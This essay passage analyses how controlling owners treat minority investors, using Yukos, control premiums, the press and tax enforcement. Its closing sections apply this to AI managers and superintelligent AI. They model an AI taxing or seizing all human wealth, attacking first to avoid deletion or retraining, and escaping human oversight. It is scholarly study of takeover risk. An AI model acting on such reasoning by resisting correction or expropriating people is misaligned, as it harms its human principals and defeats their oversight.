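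A rough calculation suggests that this sale was too small to explain the change by itself. Yukos shares traded at 6.7 times expected earnings in 2002. If the controllers diverted a dollar of profit and investors expected them to do so every year, the company would be worth $6.70 less. The controllers would then receive 20 to 41 cents less for selling 3% to 6% of the company. That loss is at most about equal to their net gain from diverting the dollar for one year, and they had been courting investors for more than a year.

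If the controllers had planned to sell 40% of the company, each dollar diverted would have cost them $2.68, enough to justify almost seven years of restraint. In 2003 ExxonMobil was interested in buying 40% to 50% of Yukos for about $25 billion, according to *Written Testimony Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (Theede, 2005), by Steven Theede, who was Yukos's chief executive when he testified. ExxonMobil's interest does not prove that the controllers had planned such a large sale in 2000. But investors may punish theft more severely than the calculation assumes, by distrusting the profits that remain, in which case a smaller sale would be enough to justify the same restraint.

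### Oil prices, taxes and protection from the state

The price of oil rose from $10 a barrel in early 1999 to $28 a year later, while Yukos cut its production costs from $9.50 a barrel to $5.50. Before tax and transport, its margin on a barrel sold at the world price rose from 50 cents to $22.50. In the one-period model, a controller takes less when money left in the company earns more, so the boom could have led Yukos's controllers to take less even if they didn't care about their reputation.

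The boom would also have raised the value of an unreformed Yukos. But other Russian oil companies benefited too, and Yousef-Martinek and colleagues report that Yukos was the only one of the five listed companies whose shares rose in 2000, gaining 700%. This suggests that investors were responding to something particular to Yukos, though perhaps only to the end of the abuses that had made its shares so cheap.

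Changes in tax law may have helped end the cheap oil sales. Selling oil cheaply to an offshore company can hide profits from the tax authorities as well as from shareholders, and Russia cut its tax on company profits to a flat 24% in 2001.

Foreign shareholders could also have offered protection against the government. Markus (2008), in *Corporate governance as political insurance*, gives this motive for reform alongside the usual one of raising money. Logvinenko (2018) argues that majority owners in Russia could let foreigners buy the remaining shares and still profit from weak property rights at home. The owners would gain capital and a market for their shares, and would be harder to expropriate. Khodorkovsky did worry about such risks, and cited diversifying Yukos's "political risk" as a reason to explore for oil abroad.

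Other Russian groups followed a similar path. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, found that the winners of the loans-for-shares auctions squeezed out minority shareholders for about three years, after which their companies outperformed state-owned ones. This fits the idea that controllers behave better once they have finished buying. These cases are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because all the groups went through the same financial crisis and recovery.

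In the spring of 2002, Yukos's competitors Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz announced that they too would pay higher dividends, appoint independent directors and seek foreign listings. Lanchner attributes this to the benefits they saw Yukos receive. If so, they were probably responding more to Yukos's share price than to any sudden need for capital.

The end of the buyouts and the controllers' interest in a higher share price explain most of Yukos's change in how it treated investors. The desire for outside capital probably also contributed, but the change came when Yukos was increasingly able to fund its own growth.

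### How the state dismantled Yukos

In July 2003 the Russian authorities arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev, and in October they arrested Khodorkovsky. The following April, the government billed Yukos $3.4 billion in taxes and penalties for 2000. By Theede's count, the claims eventually reached $27.5 billion. For 2001 and 2002 they exceeded Yukos's total revenue.

The authorities froze Yukos's assets, which made it harder to pay, and in December 2004 they auctioned its main producer, Yuganskneftegaz. An investment bank working for the government had valued it at $15 billion to $18 billion, but the bidding started below $9 billion. An unknown company won, and the state-owned oil company Rosneft bought that company almost immediately. Yukos's market value had fallen from more than $40 billion to less than $2 billion, and the company went into liquidation in 2007.

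Khodorkovsky had been funding opposition parties, and many observers saw the campaign against Yukos as political or as simple theft by officials. Yorke, in *State-led coercive takeovers in Putin's Russia*, disagrees that it was simple theft and argues that officials were trying to promote economic development and counter what they saw as threats to state sovereignty. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had not misused legal proceedings to destroy Yukos, but that its enforcement had been disproportionate (Eurasian Law Breaking News, *Strasbourg Court Orders Russia to Pay 2 Billion Euro to Yukos Shareholders*, 2014). An arbitration tribunal in The Hague, however, decided in 2014 that the arrests, tax claims and forced sale amounted to expropriation, according to the research institute IISD (2014).

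Whatever the officials' motives, foreign shareholders did not protect Yukos. It had more than 60,000 shareholders, and Americans alone held shares worth about $4 billion in October 2003.

### What minority investors recovered

In *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2014), the European Court ordered Russia to pay €1.87 billion to all Yukos shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Yukos had asked for €38 billion. The judges compensated shareholders for unlawful penalties and excessive enforcement fees, but did not accept that the company would otherwise have survived. The award came to roughly 80 euro cents a share, compared with a share price of about $10 in the summer of 2003.

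In January 2017, Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the country could not pay even this compensation. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2017), the court reasoned that compensating shareholders of a company involved in large-scale tax avoidance would violate the constitutional principles of equality and fairness. Minority investors thus lost the compensation because of how the controllers had run the company.

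A group of Spanish investors sought arbitration under a treaty between Spain and Russia. They won in 2012, when the tribunal valued Yukos at more than $60 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Favors Investors in Yukos Suit*. But a Swedish appeal court later ruled that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, which invalidated the award, according to UNIAN's *Russia strikes back with Swedish Yukos victory*.

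The former controllers have done much better, at least on paper. The Hague tribunal awarded them $50 billion, now more than $65 billion with interest. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in 2025, and Kommersant's *Английский суд признал решение Гаагского арбитража по делу ЮКОСа* (2026) reports that the High Court in London confirmed their right to enforce the award there. Russia still refuses to pay. The Jerusalem Post reports that their first recovery came from a 2024 auction of 18 Russian-owned liquor trademarks in the Netherlands.

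### Does good conduct pay when the state may take the gains?

Durnev and Fauver (2008), in *Stealing from Thieves*, use Yukos to introduce a model in which both managers and the state can take a company's profits. Money that managers have hidden is harder for the state to seize. Owners may therefore prefer weak governance, and even tolerate some theft by managers, if the state would otherwise take more.

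The same reasoning applies to a controller. Suppose a company earns 100 and its controller owns 60%. The controller can move 40 of the profit to a private firm, but half of that is lost in hiding it. The state then takes nothing, or half of the profit that remains visible:

| | Controller receives | Minority investors receive |
|---|---|---|
| No seizure, nothing hidden | 60 | 40 |
| No seizure, 40 hidden | 56 | 24 |
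| State takes half, nothing hidden | 30 | 20 |
| State takes half, 40 hidden | 38 | 12 |

A controlling owner who has nothing to fear from the state does better by leaving all profits visible. Once the state takes more than a sixth of visible profits, the owner does better by hiding money, and minority investors lose to both the state and the owner.

The fear of seizure also makes reputation less valuable. In the earlier repeated-game example, a controller who expected to need investors for 20 years valued restraint at 138 and looting at 100. If there is a 10% chance each year that the state will take the company, restraint is worth only 87. The controller then does better to loot the company and move the money abroad, even though investors would still reward restraint.

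Durnev and Fauver tested their model with governance scores and business surveys covering more than 80 countries. Companies under more predatory governments disclosed less and had weaker governance. The usual link between good governance and company performance was weaker or absent in those countries. A company's own characteristics also explained less of its governance there, which may be another reason Doidge and colleagues found that these characteristics mattered so little in poor countries.

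Bad courts and small capital markets, which often accompany predatory governments, could also explain these results. Durnev and Fauver cite a different kind of evidence, from share prices during the Yukos affair. Goriaev and Sonin (2005) found that the attacks on Yukos hurt the shares of other Russian companies, especially transparent ones. Investors apparently expected the state to take money more easily from companies whose accounts it could read.

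It is less clear that openness caused Yukos's own downfall. Lukoil had announced similar reforms and survived, but Yukos's chief executive, unlike Lukoil's, openly funded the opposition. Governance scores tend to combine dividend payments with audited accounts and independent directors. Once the state had taken Yukos's oilfields, the accounts and directors were of little use to shareholders, but shareholders still had any dividends paid before 2003.

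## Can the press, tax inspectors and social norms restrain controllers?

Tax inspectors can protect minority investors, because a controller that hides profits from shareholders usually has to hide them from the tax office too. But a government can also use tax claims to destroy a company, as Russia did with Yukos. Newspapers can embarrass a controller that no court will punish, and some controllers may hold back because they think it is wrong to take other people's money. In principle, these restraints can work even when the company doesn't need more outside capital.

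Dyck and Zingales (2002), in *Private Benefits of Control*, compared the press, tax inspectors and social norms with legal protection as restraints on controllers in 39 countries. The comparison required a measure of how much controllers take.

### What buyers pay for control

Buyers of controlling blocks often pay more per share than the stock exchange price. Their shares earn the same dividends as everyone else's, so the extra payment must be for something only the controller gets. This comparison has to use the exchange price after the sale is announced, because that price reflects what investors expect from the new controller.

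In January 1999, the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family for 508 shekels a share. After the announcement, the shares traded at 363 shekels. The Ofers therefore paid 40% more than the market price for 53% of the shares, a control premium equal to 21% of the company's market value.

Dyck and Zingales calculated it for 412 sales between 1990 and 2000. The average across countries was 14%, and Dyck and Zingales (2004) reported the same average in the published version, which uses 393 sales. Premiums differed enormously between countries:

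| Country | Sales | Average premium | Median premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 11 | 65% | 49% |
| Czech Republic | 6 | 58% | 35% |
| Italy | 8 | 37% | 16% |
| Israel | 9 | 27% | 21% |
| Poland | 5 | 11% | 8% |
| Sweden | 13 | 6% | 2% |
| United States | 47 | 2% | 2% |
| Japan | 21 | −4% | −1% |

The premium can be negative because control also has drawbacks. A controller has to keep much of its wealth in one company, and its reputation suffers if the company fails. In Japan, most of the sellers were companies in financial trouble that issued new shares to the buyer.

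High premiums could also mean that buyers had paid too much. If so, the buyers' shares should have fallen when they announced the deals, but they rose an average of 0.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The sample has other weaknesses. Buyers and sellers kept the terms secret in a third of deals, and in 82% of Czech ones. Dyck and Zingales also had to leave out sales in which the law required the buyer to offer every shareholder the same price. In Britain this rule applied to stakes of 30% or more, so the median block in the British sample was only 25%, which may not have given the buyer full control. Other things being equal, the premium was about 10 percentage points higher for blocks of more than half the shares, and they adjusted for this when they compared countries.

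### Law, newspapers or taxes?

Dyck and Zingales then tested which national characteristics were associated with low premiums. They measured the press by newspaper circulation relative to population, and tax compliance by a rating from 0 to 6. The table below gives the change in the premium, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 10% level or better.

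| | Tested alone | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder rights | −3.8* | +0.2 |
| Rule of law | −6.8* | −1.7 |
| Newspaper circulation | −5.8* | −2.6* |
| Tax compliance | −7.9* | −5.8* |

(For tax compliance alone, Dyck and Zingales give a figure of 10.7, but their coefficient and country scores imply 7.9.)

Newspaper readership and tax compliance seem to matter more than the law, but these results are fragile. Countries with good tax compliance also tend to have more newspaper readers and better law enforcement, so it is hard to separate their effects with only 39 countries. In the joint test, newspaper readership and tax compliance were both significant only at the 10% level. When Dyck and Zingales controlled for the origin of each country's legal system instead of its shareholder rights and rule of law, the newspaper effect disappeared but the tax effect remained. They also did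 not control for national income in these tests, and rich countries tend to do well on all four measures.

The Czech Republic and Poland fit this theory poorly. Both are former communist countries with similar incomes. The Czechs bought more than twice as many newspapers per person and had slightly better tax compliance, but their average control premium was five times as high. Poland had somewhat better scores for shareholder rights and the rule of law. Eleven sales across the two countries are too few to settle the question, but the comparison is a reason not to dismiss the law as an explanation.

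Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that investor protection was still associated with lower premiums between 1999 and 2007, and that premiums had fallen significantly over time.

### Shaming a controller

Dyck and Zingales describe how the American investor Robert Monks tried to change the retailer Sears. Monks first sought shareholders' votes and failed badly. He then paid for a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* that named the directors and called them the company's "non-performing assets". The directors were so embarrassed that they made every change Monks had proposed.

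The notice probably worked because the directors cared what readers of the *Wall Street Journal* thought. Newspaper circulation is a poor measure of this pressure because it doesn't reflect whether the papers investigate powerful companies or whether controllers care what their readers think.

Controllers can also buy newspapers. Several important French papers between the two world wars had voting and non-voting shares, and the price difference between them suggested what influence over the news was worth. A country where a few rich families own the papers may have high newspaper circulation but very little coverage of how those families run their companies.

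Russia offers a better test of the effect of press coverage. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied corporate governance violations there from 1999 to 2002. They found that companies were more likely to reverse a violation if British and American newspapers covered the violation. In a summary of the study, Zingales writes that one more article in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised the probability of a reversal by five percentage points.

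A simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of the press, because outrageous abuses are more likely to attract journalists and to provoke regulators and shareholders. Dyck and colleagues addressed this by using the Hermitage fund, which held shares in Russian companies and lobbied for press coverage of abuses. Its lobbying increased coverage in the foreign press, so they used its portfolio at the start of the period to predict which later abuses would get more attention for reasons unrelated to how bad they were. With this adjustment, coverage still made it more likely that an abuse would be reversed.

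This method assumes that Hermitage's ownership affected the outcome only through the press. But a large shareholder can also vote, complain to regulators and go to court. Hermitage may also have bought shares in companies whose controllers were already more likely to give in. In either case, the estimated effect of press coverage would include some of the effect of the fund's other work or its choice of companies.

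The foreign press probably had advantages over Russian newspapers. A Russian controller could not easily buy the *Financial Times* or threaten its editors, and its readers included people at banks and oil companies that he might want to do business with. Zingales adds that coverage works only if the behavior violates widely accepted norms. Many Russians might have felt little sympathy for foreign investors who had bought shares cheaply, while readers in London and New York were more likely to see cheating shareholders as a disgrace. Foreign coverage may therefore have worked partly by threatening the controller's reputation with investors. A controller who had no use for foreign money or partners, and did not care what foreigners thought, would have had little to fear from its coverage.

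The threat of having to reverse an abuse is also a weak deterrent by itself. If a controller stands to gain 10 from an abuse and has a 30% chance of having to give it back, the expected gain is 7. If one more article raises that chance to 35%, the expected gain falls to 6.5, and the abuse is still worth trying. But if a reversal also costs the controller 20 in legal fees and lost business, the same article lowers the expected gain from 1 to −0.5, and the abuse is no longer worth trying. The Russian study looked at abuses that had already happened, so it could not count the ones that fear of the press had prevented.

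Press campaigns also need somebody to run them. Hermitage had to run its own, but shared the gains from a reversal with every other minority investor. If a company's outside shareholders are all small, there may be nobody who finds a campaign worthwhile.

### The state as a minority shareholder

The tax office has a stronger incentive than a small shareholder to investigate hidden profits. Suppose a controller has hidden 100 of a company's profits, and recovering them would cost 5. A shareholder with 1% of the company would gain less than 1, so they would not pay for an investigation. At a tax rate of 24%, the state would gain 24. Unlike small shareholders, it can also demand documents and impose penalties.

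Desai, Dyck and Zingales (2005), in *Theft and Taxes*, call the state the largest minority shareholder in almost all corporations. The state has a claim on profits, and the controller can cheat it in much the same way as other minority investors, for example by selling oil cheaply, as happened in Russia.

Their model closely resembles the one-period model of tunneling. The tax takes a share t of the profits that the controller leaves in the company, but nothing from those it hides. The controller therefore takes

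S = k(1 − α(1 − t)),

where α is its cash-flow stake and k is the ease of taking. A higher tax rate makes the controller take more, just as a bad year does, because it reduces what the controller earns on money left in the company. Inspections make it take less, because they lower k.

Suppose that a company earns 100 and its controller has a 30% stake. Without a tax, k is 40. The following table shows what happens if the state introduces a tax of 24% and inspects companies more or less strictly:

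| | Controller takes | State receives | Minority investors receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax (k = 40) | 28 | 0 | 50.4 |
| Tax, no inspections (k = 40) | 30.9 | 16.6 | 36.8 |
| Tax, moderate inspections (k = 20) | 15.4 | 20.3 | 45.0 |
| Tax, strict inspections (k = 5) | 3.9 | 23.1 | 51.1 |

Minority investors gain from stricter inspections even though the company pays more tax. When inspectors force the controller to reveal another 10 of profit, the state takes 2.4 and minority investors get 70% of the remaining 7.6, or about 5.3. They would have received nothing if that profit had stayed hidden. With strict inspections, they do slightly better than they would without any tax.

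Whether stricter tax inspections help minority investors depends on who gets the hidden profits. If a company hides profits from the state and divides them fairly among all its shareholders, stricter inspections make every shareholder poorer. In this example, inspections help minority investors only if the controller keeps more than 24% of the hidden profits before the rest is shared.

Inspectors also have little reason to stop tunneling that does not reduce tax. Suppose a controller owns 60% of one company and all of another, both taxed at 24%. If the controller moves 10 of profit from the first to the second, the state receives 2.4 either way, but minority investors lose about 3. This could leave a large gap in investor protection in countries where families control many companies.

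Desai and colleagues tested the model in Russia, where the government enforced taxes more strictly after Vladimir Putin's election in 2000. Shares in the companies it targeted rose, although higher tax payments alone would have made them fall. Investors also paid a smaller premium for voting shares in these companies, which suggests that they expected control to bring fewer private benefits. The companies reorganised in ways that made it harder to divert money.

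The fall in the voting premium is the more persuasive result, because rising oil prices or a lower tax rate would tend to raise the value of voting and non-voting shares alike. But better business conditions can also reduce tunneling. Desai and colleagues also had little data, because few shares traded regularly in Moscow. In the final version, Desai, Dyck and Zingales (2007) still conclude that the Russian crackdown supports their theory.

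They also examined changes in company tax rates across countries between 1979 and 1997. Higher rates brought in more revenue only where corporate governance was very good. Elsewhere, higher rates were associated with lower revenue, as one would expect if controllers responded by hiding more income. A government that wants more revenue from badly governed companies may therefore do better to hire tax inspectors than to raise the rate.

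The argument so far assumes that the state takes only the tax it is owed. Suppose inspections are moderate, with k at 20, but rulers use the findings to seize half of all visible profits. The controller then takes 17 and minority investors receive about 29, less than the 36.8 they would get with a normal tax and no inspections.

Even a state that follows the law may not side with minority investors. For example, a 1997 Brazilian law abolished a rule requiring anyone who bought control of a company to offer holders of other voting shares the same price. The government was itself the controlling owner of the state companies it was selling, and it wanted to collect the control premium.

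### Are Scandinavian controllers more honest?

A controller with strong moral norms might not take other people's money even if it could do so secretly. Dyck and Zingales describe a 2001 paper, *Do Norms Matter?*, in which the legal scholar John Coffee proposed that norms explain why Scandinavia has good financial markets despite weak formal investor protection. Dyck and Zingales's own data show the same puzzle. The four Nordic countries in their sample averaged 3 out of 6 for shareholder rights, compared with 4.2 in common-law countries, but their average control premium was only 4%, compared with 6%.

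Social norms are hard to measure. Coffee suggested using the rate of violent crime, but Dyck and Zingales found no relationship between crime and control premiums in 36 countries. The United States had the highest crime rate in their data and a premium of 2%, while Argentina had one of the lowest and a premium of 27%. Violent crime may be a poor measure of norms among controlling owners, since most of it is committed by other people.

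Religion, which Stulz and Williamson had proposed as a measure of culture, seemed at first to explain premiums better. Premiums were about 11 percentage points higher in mainly Catholic countries, but the difference fell to 2 points and was no longer significant after Dyck and Zingales allowed for competition, newspapers and taxes. The effects of religion and law are also hard to distinguish, because 13 of the 17 Catholic countries in the sample have legal systems of French origin.

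Dyck and Zingales also used survey answers on whether cheating on taxes was ever justified. These did not help explain control premiums, while tax compliance still did, so Dyck and Zingales concluded that enforcement mattered more than morality. But people's answers may not reflect what they do. Turks disapproved of cheating more strongly than anyone else in the survey, although Turkey had poor tax compliance and an average premium of 30%. Norwegians were among the most tolerant, and Norway's premium was 1%.

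After allowing for newspapers and taxes, Dyck and Zingales still found premiums about 9 points lower in Scandinavia than in countries with French legal origins, though the difference was significant only at the 10% level. Norms could explain it, but so could anything else the four Scandinavian countries share, including wealth and the highest possible score for the rule of law.

Foreign buyers provide a more useful comparison, because buyers from different countries may buy companies in the same one. Dyck and Zingales found that buyers from countries with stronger shareholder rights paid less for control. The premium was 2.6 percentage points lower for each additional point on the six-point scale of shareholder rights. The wealth and laws of the company's country cannot explain this. Dyck and Zingales think that rules at home limit what these buyers can take from companies abroad. The buyers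 may also have followed the norms of their home countries, or worried about what people there would think.

A restraint that depends on the controller's character can fail when control is sold. Suppose that half of a company worth 100 is for sale. A buyer who would take nothing from the other shareholders values the block at 50. A buyer who would move 20 to a private firm it owns, at no cost, values the block at 60, which is the 20 plus half of the remaining 80. If the owner sells to the highest bidder, the less honest buyer will get the company.

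## Would an AI restrain itself if it no longer needed human capital or labour?

Controllers have so far been people, families, companies or governments, but an AI system could also run a company that humans own. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for this, the A-corp, which could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owner would give an AI manager a digital certificate, which the manager could use to take any legal action on the company's behalf, including selling its assets. The manager could also delegate some of these powers to other AIs.

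Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to look after an A-corp's assets, because AIs need money, energy and computing power to achieve almost any goal. A careless manager might give power to an AI with different goals, which could then expropriate the company. This gives a manager a reason to guard the assets against other AIs, but not to pass any of the profits to the human owner.

An owner who cannot overrule or replace the manager is in much the same position as a minority investor, even with 100% of the shares. Superintelligent AI managers would far outperform the best people at nearly everything. If no court could make them obey and they no longer needed human money or work, humans would still have legal title to the assets but nothing to offer the AIs controlling those assets. The studies of controlling owners did not cover this case, so applying their results to it requires inference.

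### Which of the controller's reasons would survive?

An AI that manages a company for human shareholders has no stake of its own to restrain it, unless the law lets it own shares or the owners pay it part of the profits.

Even a large stake does little to restrain an owner that can take money easily, as a superintelligent AI probably could. A stake also restrains the AI less if it can invest what it takes, which the one-period model leaves out. Suppose an AI with a 30% stake can triple any money that stays in the company, and that k, the ease of taking, is 40. By the original formula, k(1 − αR), it takes only 4 out of 100. If it can also triple the money it takes, the formula becomes kR(1 − α), and it takes 84. High returns therefore restrain the AI only if it can't earn them elsewhere.

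AIs might instead have a stake in the legal system as a whole. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once AIs outcompete people, human shareholdings will have value only if today's laws and property rights survive. He therefore wants AIs to benefit from working within those laws. He compares them to Americans with six-figure incomes, who give up about a fifth of their pay to support old people they have never met because becoming outlaws or emigrating would be worse.

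But old people in America can vote, and the state that collects the tax is stronger than any taxpayer. A commenter on the post objects that groups have rarely, if ever, kept their political power after losing all their economic power. Patel mostly writes about an earlier period, when many companies compete and people still own the chips and factories. The argument is much weaker for AIs that no longer need these from people.

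By assumption, the AI would not need future funds from people, just as a company that can finance itself does not need them from investors. It might still want particular things that people own, such as land or power stations. But it would need to buy these only once, and after the last purchase it would have no reason to keep treating the sellers well.

The wish to sell shares would not do much to restrain such an AI either. Gomes's controllers hold back because they want a good price when they sell shares to spread their risk. An AI could have this motive only if the buyers owned something it valued. If people did not, it would have to sell to other AIs, which might not care how it treated its human shareholders.

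### Taxing people instead of taking everything

An AI that has no use for human investment may still want what people produce. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as possible. People cannot punish it or escape from it. It can take everything they have, or it can tax their output each year, like Olson's stationary bandit, and leave them enough to keep producing. It could also pay them, but in this model it never does, because it keeps more by taxing them.

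If the AI takes everything, it gets S now and a smaller amount, s, in each later year, because people have little reason or ability to produce more. If it taxes them, it gets T every year. It does better to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is its discount factor. The reason is easiest to see if the AI is thinking of waiting one more year before taking everything. By waiting, it gives up S − T now and gains S − s next year.

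Thompson gives no numbers, but suppose S is 100. The table shows how patient the AI has to be for different values of T and s. The last column expresses the same limit as a yearly return. If the AI can earn more than that return by investing what it takes, and cares only about its total wealth, it will take everything.

| Yearly tax (T) | Yearly yield after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed | Highest return elsewhere |
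|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0.78 | 29% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.94 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (impossible) | 0% |

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. This is plausible, but such an AI might still act impatiently. If it thought there was a 30% chance each year that someone would shut it down, its discount factor would be at most 0.7, and it would take everything in all four cases. An AI whose own investments grew by 30% a year would do the same, even if it was certain to survive. Bulow and Rogoff's sovereign debtor had a similar reason to default, because it could invest the money it kept.

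Human output may also lose its value. Suppose the AI's discount factor is 0.95, T starts at 30 and falls by 10% a year, and s is always a third of T. The AI then taxes people for 14 years and takes everything in the fifteenth. So a long period of restraint would be poor evidence that the AI would continue to restrain itself.

Thompson assumes that T is larger than s, but this may be false if the AI can replace people. For example, an AI that could tax a mining town for 30 a year might earn 40 a year by seizing the mine and running it with robots. Patience would not protect the miners in that case, because a more patient AI would value the extra 10 a year more highly and so gain more from replacing them.

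### Would human work stay worth having?

Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worthwhile to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates this with a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of income, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Thompson suggests that a superintelligent AI would similarly work on interstellar engineering and leave people to make zinc, which would give it something to tax.

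A forum post, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, objects that comparative advantage predicts gains for both sides only if the stronger side cannot seize the other's resources or force it to work. Thompson largely accepts this, since the AI in the model takes part of people's output and gives them nothing in return. Thompson needs comparative advantage only to show that the AI would gain from keeping people productive.

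Whether an AI would gain from employing people depends on whether they use up the resources it is short of. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI that was short of chips could gain by giving people work that would otherwise occupy them. But if it was short of energy, which people do need, and could do the work more efficiently than they could, it would do better to seize the world's power supply and let them starve.

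Suppose replacing one person's work for a year would take computing power worth 100 to the AI, and the land and energy the person needs that year are worth 40 to it. The AI gains 60 by keeping the person alive. If better chips reduce the value of the computing power needed to 30, the AI loses 10 by keeping the person alive, even though the person works as well as before.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace people, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Wages could still be high, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can be a lot of money. But to an AI deciding whether to keep people, their work can be worth no more than the computing power needed to replace them.

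People might remain useful for longer in physical jobs. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to the case where moving around and handling objects take far more computing power than mathematics. People could then keep some essential physical jobs for a long time, or indefinitely if computing power stopped growing.

This would give an AI a reason to keep people who work, but no reason to pay dividends to shareholders who do not. The AI might still enslave the workers. Thompson accepts this possibility, and expects the AI to provide food, health care and education only as far as these increased what it could extract.

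### Rivals, advance payment and bribes

Thompson also considers cases where people have more ways to protect themselves. If a government can punish the AI, and people lose less by punishing it than by tolerating theft, the AI will buy what it wants. This is the ordinary legal remedy, and it fails once the AI can evade any punishment.

People might then be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that s is now what the local AI can still collect after they leave. In the example with S at 100 and T at 30, if s falls from 10 to 2 when people leave, the discount factor needed falls from 0.78 to 0.71. But the threat of leaving doesn't work if the AIs collude or if none of them wants more people. Human shareholders have an additional problem, because they can't take their companies' factories with them when they leave.

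In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with people and no interest in their future. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI then has little to steal, so it may pay them in advance to produce more. If it would gain E from the goods and I from ignoring people and doing something else, it pays if

β ≥ I/E,

where β is the discount factor over the time it has to wait for the goods. If E is 20 and I is 15, β must be at least 0.75. If the goods are worth only 14 to the AI, it will not pay however patient it is.

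People's ability to withhold their labour protects their future work but not their existing wealth. They can refuse to mine more zinc, but they cannot withhold a factory that the AI already controls. This protection also depends on the AI being unable to force people to work.

An AI that is indifferent to people's resources might not steal them, but it could still do enormous harm, for example by polluting the places where people live. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if it did more harm. But being willing to pay does not make them able to. If stopping the pollution would cost the AI 10, people would have to offer something it values at more than 10, and it has no use for what they own. If they did have something it wanted, the AI might take it instead of accepting it as a bribe.

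Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. The model supports this only if human output is worth more to the AI than whatever else it could do with the same resources. Otherwise, even a patient AI might take everything.

### Giving AIs contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein study AIs less powerful than Thompson's. These AIs have goals that people do not share and could do great harm, but they might lose a war with humans. The law currently treats AIs as property, so a company can delete or retrain any system whose goals it dislikes. An AI that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike before the AI does.

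Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked. The numbers are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI does not attack | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would be an unreliable solution. People could still make the AI work for them, but to avoid a war they would have to leave it more than the 1,000 it could expect from fighting. They would also have to keep more than 3,000 for themselves, or they would do better to leave the AI alone. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. The AI might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that cost them money.

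One proposal is to give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the winner could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading a vaccine for computing power. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each side, slightly more than a successful attack.

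This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say including it would generally just require more deals, but adding deals is not always enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an infinite number are worth only 3,000 in total today. Frequent trade can solve this problem. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, 84 deals a year are enough.

The model's treatment of past deals is a more serious weakness, because an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI could probably keep much of what it had earned. It would then compare the gain from attacking only with the value of future deals, so even a thousand years of profitable trade would not protect people who had nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation also requires that nobody knows which deal will be the last, because cooperation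 would otherwise break down.

Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side may attack because it fears that the other will. An AI that values future trade at 5,001 will trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 0.1%. If it values trade at 10,000, it will accept a risk of up to 83%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights early, while people could still dominate AIs, because this would be a sacrifice and therefore a credible sign that people intended to cooperate.

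Salib and Goldstein also recognise that an AI could use its property to become more powerful, until it no longer needed people or feared them. To prevent this, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to get better at particular tasks that people still do best. But these rules would have to work before the AI became too strong to punish. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that powerful, humans will die whether or not the AIs get rights.

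The expected losses from fighting might restrain an AI for longer than the benefits of trade. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, each side has an equal chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and would do better to accept any peaceful division that gave it more. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could keep the expected losses high by preparing to destroy something that AIs value more than humans do, such as the factories that make advanced chips.

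The risk and destruction of war could restrain an AI even if people had nothing to sell, but this may not protect much of their property. If an AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of all resources, it could expect to gain about 98% of them by fighting. It would therefore have no reason to leave people more than about 2%, whatever share of the world's companies they legally owned.

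## Would AIs respect human property to keep the trust of other AIs?

An AI that could take human property without a fight might still hold back if it depended on other AIs that would learn of the theft. Gilson similarly suggested that companies may treat minority investors well to convince customers and suppliers that they keep their word.

In *The case for AI property rights* (2026), Guive Assadi considers a future in which human labour is obsolete and people live off their land and shares. He argues that AIs would still respect this property if they owned property themselves. Any AI that saw other AIs rob humans would wonder whether it might be next. It would have less reason to work and invest, so there would be less for the robbers to buy. Unlike Thompson or Salib and Goldstein, Assadi does not assume that AIs want anything people produce.

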